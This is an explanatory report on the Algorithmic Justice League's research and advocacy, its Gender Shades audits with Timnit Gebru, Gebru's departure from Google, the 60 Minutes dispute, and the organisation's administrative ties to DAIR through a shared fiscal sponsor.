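# The Algorithmic Justice League's relations with Timnit Gebru, DAIR and the AI ethics field

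## What is the Algorithmic Justice League, and who are the people and groups around it?

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is a US advocacy organisation that works to expose and reduce harm from biased artificial intelligence. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who calls herself a "poet of code", founded it in 2016 while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. AJL is part of the algorithmic fairness movement, which is made up of researchers, advocates and organisations that study and oppose unequal treatment by automated systems. Accounts of the movement often group AJL with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who wrote an influential paper with Buolamwini, and with three research institutes: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, the AI Now Institute, and Data & Society. These people and groups are connected in different ways, and the paper by Buolamwini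 and Gebru is weak evidence that their organisations work together.

### From a white mask to an organisation

Buolamwini had run into the problem before she reached MIT. In *Code4Rights, Code4All*, a 2016 TEDx talk, she recalled programming a robot to play peek-a-boo as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech. The robot could not detect her face, so she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment. Later, on a tour of start-ups in Hong Kong, she watched a demonstration robot respond to every visitor except her. Its developers had used the same off-the-shelf software she had.

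Joy Buolamwini built the Aspire Mirror at the Media Lab in 2015. It was a sheet of half-silvered glass over a screen, with a webcam that tracked the viewer's face so the screen could lay an image, such as a lion, over the reflection. In an essay on Google Arts & Culture, she describes how the software kept losing her face but detected her lighter-skinned colleagues' faces almost immediately. The mirror worked when she put on a white Halloween mask. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Our Mission* page, the software also detected a face she had drawn on her palm.

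Testing one face with one webcam cannot separate the effect of skin colour from that of lighting or camera quality. Colleagues who used the same equipment provide a rough control, but Buolamwini's explanation, that developers had trained the software on too few dark faces, still needed a proper test. A 2016 Georgetown Law report gave her a reason to pursue it by showing that police could search the faces of more than 117 million American adults with systems that nobody had audited for accuracy.

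She announced AJL in the TEDx talk and invited people to report bias, request audits or volunteer as testers through a website. Georgia Tech, her old university, pointed readers to her post about the project that December in a notice titled *The Algorithmic Justice League* (2016). The Media Lab's project page, *Algorithmic Justice League*, lists only Buolamwini. AJL seems to have begun as one student's project, well before it had a managing director and policy advisers.

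### Research, art and advocacy

AJL's research is based on algorithmic audits, which are structured tests, often run by outsiders, of whether an automated system fails or harms some groups more than others. The best known is Gender Shades, which Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018.

Buolamwini set out the theory behind the art in her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), where she argued that error rates strip a failure of its context and leave out the harm to the person affected. She therefore paired the algorithmic audit with an "evocative audit", which includes a "counter-demo" that lets an audience witness the problem. Her main example is the spoken-word piece "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", built around commercial systems' mistakes on the faces of famous Black women. One such caption, shown in her Ford Foundation video *Fighting the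 "coded gaze"*, describes Michelle Obama as a young man. The thesis puts the combined reach of Gender Shades and the spoken-word piece at more than a million people, though this figure doesn't measure how many companies or legislators changed course.

"Coded gaze" is Buolamwini's term for bias in software that reflects the priorities and prejudices of the people with the power to shape it.

AJL's advocacy is more conventional. Buolamwini has testified before Congress, and on its *facial recognition technology* page AJL calls for a moratorium on government use of the technology until the law sets limits. In a current campaign on its home page, AJL asks air travellers to consider refusing face scans at US airports and to report what happened there.

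Four principles guide AJL's work: affirmative consent, meaningful transparency, continuous oversight with accountability, and "actionable critique", by which it means trying to end harmful practices "rather than name and shame". This last principle is in slight tension with the audits that named IBM and Microsoft, but the two can be reconciled if public naming is seen as a way to press companies to fix problems. Researchers can test whether it has that effect.

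### Detection, classification and recognition

The mirror failed at a simpler task than the one police use face software for. *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer for general readers by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), sorts face software by the question it is used to answer.

- Face detection answers whether an image contains a face, and where. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each person before taking a picture.
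- Gender classification labels a face as male or female without establishing whose it is. A shop might use it to estimate how many of its customers are women.
- Facial recognition matches a face to an identity. It may check one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or search many records, as when police compare a suspect's photograph with a database of mugshots.

People ordinarily use "facial recognition" for all of these, and AJL often does too. Buolamwini used the phrase in her TEDx talk for the software that could not detect her. In *Role Models in AI*, an interview with Gebru for the education nonprofit AI4ALL, Halmi introduced Gender Shades as a finding about "facial recognition AI", although the study tested gender classification.

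The looseness matters because the errors have different consequences. A detection failure means the software misses a person's face, a classification error gives the person the wrong label, and a false match can make them a suspect. The Algorithmic Justice League recounts that in April 2019 a facial recognition system misidentified Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, as a suspect in the Easter church bombings in Sri Lanka. She received death threats even though the police corrected the mistake. An error rate for gender classification does not measure how often such false matches happen. The tasks are still connected, since software usually has to detect a face before it can classify or match it.

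### Gebru and Raji

Timnit Gebru was born in Addis Ababa to Eritrean parents and received asylum in the United States as a teenager. She earned two degrees in electrical engineering at Stanford and worked on audio hardware at Apple before returning to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity*, 2025). Her doctoral research used Google Street View pictures of cars to estimate the income, race and voting patterns of neighbourhoods. In 2017 she joined Microsoft Research in New York as a postdoctoral researcher in its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, where part of her job was to expose bias in everyday products. She moved to Google in 2018.

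Gebru also co-founded Black in AI with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. She had counted six Black people, including herself, among about 8,500 attendees at the field's leading conference in 2016. Black in AI gives Black researchers a place to share work and find collaborators across continents. It also presses the field on obstacles that others overlook, such as access to visas. Gebru told Halmi that half of Ethiopians who apply for a US or British visa do not get one, which keeps people from attending conferences and taking up university places.

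Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studied engineering at the University of Toronto, worked with Buolamwini on AJL's next major audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether companies improved their products after an audit had publicly named them. AJL calls its supporters "agents of change", and its website refers to Raji as "Agent Deb Raji".

### DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society

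Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, a year after her disputed exit from Google. Its researchers, organisers and activists work from North America, Europe and Africa. They publish studies of the harms of current AI systems, and tools and frameworks for the technology they want built instead. DAIR starts from the belief that AI "is not inevitable", and its stated aims include blocking AI where it does more harm than good.

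Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, after a 2016 symposium they led with the White House. The institute is now independent of the university. It produces reports and policy proposals on AI's social effects, increasingly on the concentration of power in the technology industry. In 2018 it published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, under which public agencies would disclose their automated systems and let outside experts examine them.

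The technology scholar danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, in New York in 2014. Its social scientists and other researchers publish reports on how data and automation affect work, public life and inequality.

Gebru, Crawford and boyd all worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies that Gender Shades tested. Their shared employer helps explain why people in the field know one another, but it does not mean their institutes are connected.

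### Two strands of the algorithmic fairness movement

Some people and groups in the movement define and measure fairness mathematically, while others ask who holds power over a system and whether anyone should use it at all. Many, including AJL, do both, but the two kinds of work require different evidence.

Researchers compare a quantity, such as the share of faces that software mislabels, across groups. The result can depend on which groups they choose. Suppose software mislabels no lighter-skinned men, 20% of lighter-skinned women, 20% of darker-skinned men and no darker-skinned women, with equal numbers in each group. The error rate is then 10% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people. Testing by gender or skin tone alone would show no gap, even though half the people face a 20% error rate and the other half face none. Intersectional evaluation, which measures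 performance for combined groups as well as for each trait alone, reveals the gap. For this reason, Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, listed "single-axis evaluation norms" among the sources of AI harm.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which quantity should be equal across groups. Suppose a lender's system flags 80% of the people who would default on a loan and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay, in each of two groups of 100 applicants. If 50 people in one group would default, the system flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. If only 20 in the other group would default, it flags 32 people, 16 of them correctly. The error rates are identical, but 80% of the flags are correct in the first group and only half in the second. As long as the system wrongly flags some people, equal error rates will make flags less reliable for the group with the lower default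 rate. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, and that choice is usually made by people other than the applicants.

That choice raises questions of power. In 2019 tenants in Brooklyn opposed a landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrances to two rent-stabilised buildings. According to the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), the landlord had not obtained consent, evaluated the system's accuracy or guaranteed the privacy of the data. Better accuracy would have addressed only one of these complaints. AJL also quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who calls facial recognition "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". In a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru extended the argument to the current debate over advanced AI, accusing technology executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability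 under existing laws.

Those who measure error rates have a good reply, which is that errors harm people now and a number gives a company or regulator something to check. Buolamwini told Congress about a transgender Uber driver who faced more than 100 identity checks in 18 months and then lost access to the app. She calls this extra burden "exclusion overhead". An error rate captures only part of it, because a driver who eventually passes a check has still lost time and fares. Which argument weighs more depends on the use. A more accurate check would help a driver locked out of work, as would removing the check, but it would do little for a tenant who never agreed to be scanned.

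Both sides of the movement have met since February 2018 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, originally called FAT* and now FAccT. The conference brings together computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. Buolamwini and Gebru published Gender Shades in its first proceedings.

### Five kinds of tie

Sharing a conference, or even a cause, leaves open what two groups actually do for each other. Five kinds of tie need separate evidence.

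| Tie | What it involves | What would document it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | People from both groups produce a study together | Author lists and acknowledgements |
| Public support | One group or its leader speaks up for the other | Statements and signed letters |
| Shared staff | The same person holds posts in both groups | Staff pages and dated biographies |
| Shared funding or administration | Both depend on one grant, or one body handles money or paperwork for the other | Grant records and accounts |
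| Joint campaigns | Both organisations put their names and work behind one public demand | Petitions, pledges and launch notices |

The Heising-Simons Foundation, which granted $400,000 for AJL's work in 2023, describes AJL as a project of Code for Science and Society. That organisation is AJL's fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives money and handles administration for a project without its own charitable status. This is a documented tie between AJL and its sponsor, but it would not make AJL a partner of the sponsor's other projects. Two groups that win separate grants from one foundation do not share funding in the sense used here either.

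On the cover of her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini thanks Raji and the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock for "critical input". This shows that they helped with the text, but not whether either held a post at AJL at the time. The Safe Face Pledge is firmer evidence of a joint campaign, because AJL names a privacy centre at Georgetown Law as its partner and the pledge asked companies for specific commitments on their use of face software.

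Gender Shades is joint research by Buolamwini, who led AJL, and Gebru, who worked for Microsoft Research at the time. It came out almost four years before DAIR was founded, so it cannot count as a collaboration between AJL and DAIR.

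## What did Buolamwini and Gebru find together, and what did they come to doubt?

Gender Shades began as Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, which she completed in 2017. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* traces the project to 2016 and to her own trouble with face detection software. Around that time she met Gebru, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru began advising Buolamwini on how to publish her results.

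When the paper came out in February 2018, Buolamwini listed her affiliation as the MIT Media Lab and Gebru listed hers as Microsoft Research, an arm of one of the companies they had audited. Neither listed AJL, so the organisation had no formal part in the paper. According to Simonite, Gebru had given her managers little notice that the study included Microsoft. A product manager questioned her about it, but the lab's homepage later featured a New York Times article on the findings.

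### A benchmark of parliamentarians

A benchmark is a set of test images with known correct answers. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two benchmarks that other researchers were using and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Software could score well on either while often failing on darker faces.

They built a replacement from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites offer their photographs under permissive licences. The six countries also rank high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations fall towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

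Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because skin can differ greatly within one racial category, and because racial categories vary by country. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk and which has six skin types. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face. They grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", so that an error of one step would usually leave a person in the same group. The scale is crude for this purpose, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white.

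They assigned gender labels based on names, titles and appearance. They used only "male" and "female", as the companies did, so the benchmark could not measure how the software treated people who are neither.

### Who the software got wrong

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. They included Face++ because earlier work had found that facial recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on people from their own regions. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service mislabelled.

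| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A buyer who saw only IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% would not know that the rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the sample but accounted for about 61% of IBM's errors (0.213 × 34.7, or about 7.4 of the 12.1 percentage points). Lighter-skinned men were 30.3% of the sample and accounted for less than 1% of the errors.

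The Face++ results show most clearly why intersectional evaluation is needed, because neither dark skin nor gender alone can explain the service's errors. It did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but mislabelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 6.0% of lighter-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and vary less in pose. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and the parliament included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members, and the gap remained. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that parliament and none of the other members. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, and IBM mislabelled 33.1%.

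This check is persuasive, but it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, compared with about 154 darker-skinned women, so a single extra mistake would have raised the lighter-skinned group's error rate by almost four percentage points. It also doesn't establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the companies' training images.

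### What the study did not test

Gender Shades tested only gender classification, though people often describe it as a study of facial recognition, as the New York Times did in its headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, If You're a White Guy". In *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, complained that coverage of the follow-up study made the same mistake and called the allegations against Amazon "more fiction than fact".

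ITIF was right about the terminology, but facial recognition also turned out to have error rates that differed widely between demographic groups. Buolamwini and Gebru had left that question to later research. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face algorithms. When the software checked whether a person was who they claimed to be, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The highest rates were often for African American women.

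### Testing the companies again

For their follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three services again in August 2018. They added Kairos, whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon, which was marketing its Rekognition service to police.

All three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. The gap between the best and worst served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The two newcomers performed more like the original three had a year earlier. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

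Amazon and Kairos cannot serve as a control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Companies were also updating their products for other reasons. Better evidence that the audit mattered comes from IBM and Microsoft, which both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Some of the improvement may have been specific to the test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the portraits, but the 2018 paper contained enough information for anyone to assemble a similar set.

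### Amazon's objections and the researchers' letter

Amazon rejected the findings. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, made four main objections:

- The researchers had tested gender classification, and Amazon sells facial recognition as a separate feature with different underlying technology.
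- They had not said what confidence threshold they used. A threshold tells the software to discard any answer it is not sure enough about, and Amazon recommends 99% for police work.
- They had used an old version, which Amazon had updated in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification across six ethnic groups.

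The first objection is correct but limited, and the NIST results later that year made it much less reassuring. The third is also fair, but customers had been able to buy the version that Raji and Buolamwini tested.

The argument about thresholds is weaker. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own replication of the audit, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. In the 2017 test, IBM's software gave its lowest confidence scores to darker-skinned women, so a high threshold excludes many of the faces that are hardest to classify. A threshold can be sensible when the software is in use, but a company that reports results this way should also say how many people in each group it left out.

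Wood did not publish the figures from Amazon's own test that would have answered the audit, which were separate error rates for women and men within each ethnic group.

In spring 2019 a group of AI researchers replied with an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until there were laws and safeguards against misuse. Gebru signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. So did Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. The signatories argued that researchers consider face analysis and facial recognition closely related and can train both on the same data, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other.

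Counts of the letter's signatories vary, probably because it gained names after its release. Metz and Singer reported at least 25 in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* counted about 45. A later article on the MIT Media Lab's website, *Black women AI and overcoming historical patterns of abuse*, gave more than 70.

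Gebru had not worked on the Amazon audit, so her signature clearly showed public support for Buolamwini and Raji. She signed as an individual while working at Google.

### Why accuracy was not enough

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) questioned their own method, warning that a well-meant audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect. The colleagues were Buolamwini, who again gave the MIT Media Lab as her affiliation, and Margaret Mitchell, Joonseok Lee and Emily Denton, who worked with Gebru at Google.

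The paper sets out five ethical concerns, the first of which is scope. An auditor who picks one task, a few companies and certain groups of people also picks what is likely to get fixed. The authors tested this by running face software on more than gender classification, and found that companies had mainly fixed gender classification, where earlier audits had exposed them. A company could therefore point to its much better score on that task while other parts of the same product still worked worse for some groups.

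Their second concern is procedural fairness, which includes whether a company built a system responsibly and whether its customers use it fairly. Error rates measure only the system's output. A police force could use a system that is equally accurate for everyone and still choose to run most of its searches on Black people.

The other three are tensions that an auditor has to manage and probably cannot resolve:

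- Privacy conflicts with representation. Testing software on more kinds of people requires more photographs of them. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, although the people who uploaded them could not have known that they would end up in face research.
- Intersectional evaluation conflicts with the need for groups. An auditor has to sort people into categories to compare error rates, but a category such as "darker-skinned women" covers people who differ in many other ways, and a male/female label has no place for some people at all.
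- Transparency conflicts with overexposure. Outsiders need details of an audit to check it, but a company can use the same details to tune its product to the test, and publishing the images exposes the people in them.

AJL has since faced the privacy problem itself. European data protection law now covers many of the parliamentary portraits, so for the fifth anniversary of Gender Shades, AJL stopped distributing them and announced that it would release the services' original responses instead.

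### Can a better score legitimise surveillance?

Critics had been arguing more broadly that pressing companies to make face software more accurate helps them sell it. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, made a version of this argument in written testimony to the House Oversight Committee. She warned that narrow standards could provide "checkbox certification", letting a company call its technology safe and fair without accounting for how customers would use it. She wanted governments and companies to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings.

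Whittaker was criticising weak standards and did not single out Gender Shades, but her objection applies to an audit that ends in a score. Amazon, for example, had already cited its own clean test results to defend a product it was selling to police.

Buolamwini and Gebru had left themselves open to this in 2018 by defining accountability as reporting error rates for each group and working to close the gaps. They said only briefly that it should also include consent and redress. In *Saving Face*, they later answered that an audit can justify stopping the use of a system but cannot justify using it. Raji and Buolamwini agreed when they revised their Amazon paper for a wider audience, writing that the threat to civil liberties remains even as accuracy gaps shrink. Buolamwini had also been using the Safe Face Pledge to ask companies to limit how systems are used, and Gebru and Denton later wrote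 a book-length argument for the field to go "beyond fairness".

This answer seems logically right. A high error rate is a good reason not to use a system to identify suspects, but lowering it doesn't settle whether police should be searching those faces in the first place. But auditors can't control what a company does with a good result. They can reduce the risk by saying in advance which uses they would oppose at any level of accuracy. The signatories of the letter to Amazon had not quite done this, since they asked for a halt until there were safeguards.

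### Did the research make companies stop selling to police?

In June 2020 IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition market. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell its facial recognition to police until there was a federal law. People in the algorithmic fairness movement sometimes credit the audits for these decisions.

The timing suggests a more immediate cause. Amazon had known about its results since at least January 2019 and had disputed them since then. It changed course about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, amid protests across the United States. MediaJustice, an advocacy group that campaigned against Rekognition, attributed the halt to the protests. The Algorithmic Justice League is similarly restrained in its own account, saying that the companies acted after Floyd's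 murder and as resistance to biometric surveillance was increasing.

Error rates alone also don't seem to explain Microsoft's halt. Its gap on the benchmark had fallen to 1.5 points by August 2018, almost two years before it announced the halt in 2020, so a new finding of bias in its gender classification did not prompt the decision.

Most likely, the audits and campaigns had made facial recognition an obvious product for companies to give up, and the protests led them to do it when they did. By that time, the American Civil Liberties Union had run its own test of Rekognition and campaigned for local limits on police surveillance, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had restricted face surveillance. The audits supplied some of the evidence for these campaigns and restrictions. According to The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, two federal bills, state bills in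 New York and Massachusetts, and Oakland's ban all cited the research.

The halts were also limited. Amazon's moratorium, which it extended in May 2021, applied only to police. US senator Markey (2026) wrote to Amazon's chief executive that the company had added facial recognition to its Ring doorbells in 2025. Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still list gender among the attributes the service returns for a face.

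Some facial recognition software still has large error gaps. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of software that police use to search custody photographs. At a low match threshold, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so the combined rate hid how often the software failed for Black women, much as IBM's 12.1% had in 2017. These figures describe one product at one setting, and a stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches.

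## How did AJL respond to Gebru's exit from Google, and how is it linked to DAIR?

Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December 2020, and Buolamwini publicly criticised the company within two days. AJL itself publicly supported Gebru five months later, in a dispute with CBS. Gebru launched DAIR at the end of 2021, and it came to share a fiscal sponsor with AJL, but there is no record of the two organisations working together on a project.

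### The disputed paper

Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Saving Face*. In 2020 she and several Google colleagues wrote a paper with outside researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender, about large language models, which learn the patterns of human language from huge collections of text. Google was already using one in its search engine. The paper, later published as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", surveyed the models' known problems, such as bias and environmental impact.

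Simonite and an interview Gebru gave to MIT Technology Review supply most of the sequence that followed.

- On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She set a deadline of 27 November.
- On 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager Samy Bengio read her a list of objections that he was not allowed to send her. By her account, it complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology.
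- On 27 November Gebru sent a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.
- On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted it or removed the names.
- On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. She told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had prepared her team.

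Gebru sent her other email to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the company's leaders to account for them, and suggested they look for ways to apply pressure from outside.

### Was she fired?

Kacholia answered the next day. According to Vice's *AI Ethicists Are Outraged After Google Fired a Respected Black Researcher*, Kacholia rejected Gebru's conditions in an email that Gebru quoted, and accepted her resignation "immediately, effective today". Kacholia explained the haste by saying that parts of Gebru's message to the internal list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced that Google had fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, told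 staff that she had resigned.

The two accounts agree that Gebru had offered to leave if Google refused her conditions, so Google had some basis for calling her exit a resignation. But they also agree that she had proposed to leave later, and that Google chose the date and cited her conduct. "Fired" therefore seems the better description of what happened on 2 December.

Dean and Gebru also disagreed about the review. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru replied that the paper had 128 citations, and that she had warned the public relations and policy staff before writing it and sought comments from more than 30 researchers. Both could be right about the procedure,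 since asking colleagues for comments is not the same as getting formal approval. Dean's complaints about missing research are harder to reconcile with an order to retract, because revision can usually fix such gaps, and Gebru had asked how to revise the paper.

*Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that on 16 December Gebru's Ethical AI team demanded that Google bring her back at a higher level, that Dean and Kacholia apologise, and that Kacholia be removed from the team's chain of command. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff he was investigating. In February 2021 the company fired Mitchell too, alleging that she had moved confidential documents out of its systems.

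### What Buolamwini said, and what AJL said

An open letter supporting Gebru appeared on 3 December, asking Google to explain why it had rejected the paper and to commit to research integrity. TechTarget's *Hundreds support former Google AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* (2020) counted 591 signatures from Google employees and 823 from others. This is consistent with *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), which reported more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others had signed, according to MIT Technology Review. None of these reports names Buolamwini or AJL as a signatory, though either may have signed.

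On Twitter, Buolamwini defended Gebru against people who "would rather see us cower than own our power". She then told the Associated Press that ousting Gebru for demanding research integrity "severely undermines Google's credibility" on AI ethics and algorithmic auditing. In a 4 December email quoted in *Google AI researcher's exit sparks ethics, bias concerns* (Obrien, 2020), she called Gebru "an all-star free agent".

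Her point about auditing had some merit. Gebru had published Gender Shades while working for Microsoft, one of the companies it embarrassed, and kept her job. At Google, a dispute over a paper surveying problems that other researchers had already described led to her departure, so outsiders had reason to doubt that Google would let its own staff publish an unwelcome audit. One dispute doesn't show how Google treated ethics research in general, though Gebru said managers had watered down her team's results before.

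It is less clear whether Buolamwini was speaking for AJL. Obrien identifies her as a graduate researcher at MIT, while Kahn, quoting the same criticism, identifies her as AJL's founder. AJL's press page lists a 2020 award from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji for their research, but nothing about Gebru leaving Google. AJL may have posted about it elsewhere, but on this evidence the support came from Buolamwini personally. She also stressed the personal tie in an essay for the online magazine OneZero, calling the three women "an Enduring Sisterhood of Face Queens" in the title.

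Gebru also voiced support for AJL. Two weeks after leaving Google, she told MIT Technology Review that public awareness of AI's harms had grown, and credited AJL as one of the groups doing "a lot of work" on it.

### The 60 Minutes dispute

AJL spoke as an organisation in May 2021. On 16 May the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on police use of facial recognition. It interviewed two Black men from Detroit whom police had arrested after false matches, a NIST scientist, and Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown's privacy centre. It did not mention Buolamwini, Gebru or Raji. Goforth points out in *‘60 Minutes’ ran a segment on racial bias in facial recognition* that the programme called NIST's 2019 tests a "landmark study", and that NIST had cited Buolamwini's thesis and her paper with Raji.

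In The Lily's *60 Minutes ran an episode about algorithm bias*, Buolamwini said she had spent eight to ten hours over a few months with the show's producers, recommending research and building a demonstration of how software analyses a face. She said they had cancelled her on-camera interview at the last minute. Gebru called the result a "complete erasure of our work", and Raji said it was not due to "benign ignorance".

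AJL published its own response, accusing the programme of erasing the "pioneering work" of all three women. This is the clearest case of AJL itself, not only its founder, publicly supporting Gebru. AJL had raised a similar concern before, when it responded to the New York Times's omission of women researchers with the poem "Voicing Erasure".

CBS News replied two days after the broadcast with *An editor's note on our report, "Facial Recognition"* (2021). It called Buolamwini "an important part of the research we did" and said it had last been in touch with her in February. It said the report had come to focus on the software police use, the lack of national guidelines and the two arrests, which took up all the available time. It thanked "dozens of sources" it had not named. The note mentioned Buolamwini and AJL, but not Gebru or Raji.

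CBS had a reasonable case for its focus, since police use facial recognition, which NIST had tested and Gender Shades had not. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting all credit, since one sentence would have been enough. Garvie, who had appeared in the programme, agreed that it was "missing a crucial part of the story".

Buolamwini also helped create a petition on the campaign site OrganizeFor, and it gathered about 6,000 signatures. The petition asked CBS to apologise, formally credit every source who informed its productions, and make a segment by the end of the year about Black women who study algorithmic harm, including Gebru and Raji. It contrasted the network's "Black Lives Matter" statements in 2020 with its failure to acknowledge Black women's labour.

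The demand to credit every source went too far, because some sources speak to journalists only on condition of anonymity. The petition is evidence of a tie because it shows Buolamwini campaigning for recognition of Gebru's work. It names Gebru as someone CBS should feature, but that doesn't establish that she helped run the campaign.

### DAIR's launch and the shared sponsor

In her interview after leaving Google, Gebru said that researchers needed more choices than corporate funding or DARPA, the US military's research agency. She launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit, as an institute outside universities and large technology companies. The launch notice, Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, names Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines, and the data scientist Ciira wa Maina as advisers. It also describes how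 DAIR fellow Raesetje Sefala used satellite images to study how racial segregation in South African neighbourhoods changed.

The Root's *Timnit Gebru and Other Black Women Researchers* described DAIR as joining a group of institutions led by Black women that included AJL. It grouped them by their leadership and goals, and did not claim that they were partners.

The firmest link between AJL and DAIR is an administrative one through Code for Science and Society, which took on DAIR as a sponsored project at its launch and later became AJL's fiscal sponsor. The sponsor's announcement about AJL is undated, but it refers to the founder as "Dr. Joy Buolamwini", and she completed her doctorate in 2022. The Heising-Simons Foundation describes AJL as one of the sponsor's projects in its record of a 2023 grant. AJL therefore probably joined in 2022 or 2023, at least several months after DAIR.

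The announcement calls AJL's arrangement with its sponsor, Code for Science and Society, "an intentional collaboration" as well as a financial one. Neither AJL's announcement nor DAIR's mentions the other organisation.

It is uncertain whether both organisations are still with the sponsor. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation made a grant listed under DAIR's own name, with an address in Oakland, California. This might mean that DAIR now receives money directly, but foundations can also list a sponsored project by name. Neither the sponsor's announcements nor the grant records give a departure date for either organisation.

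### Funders, staff and projects

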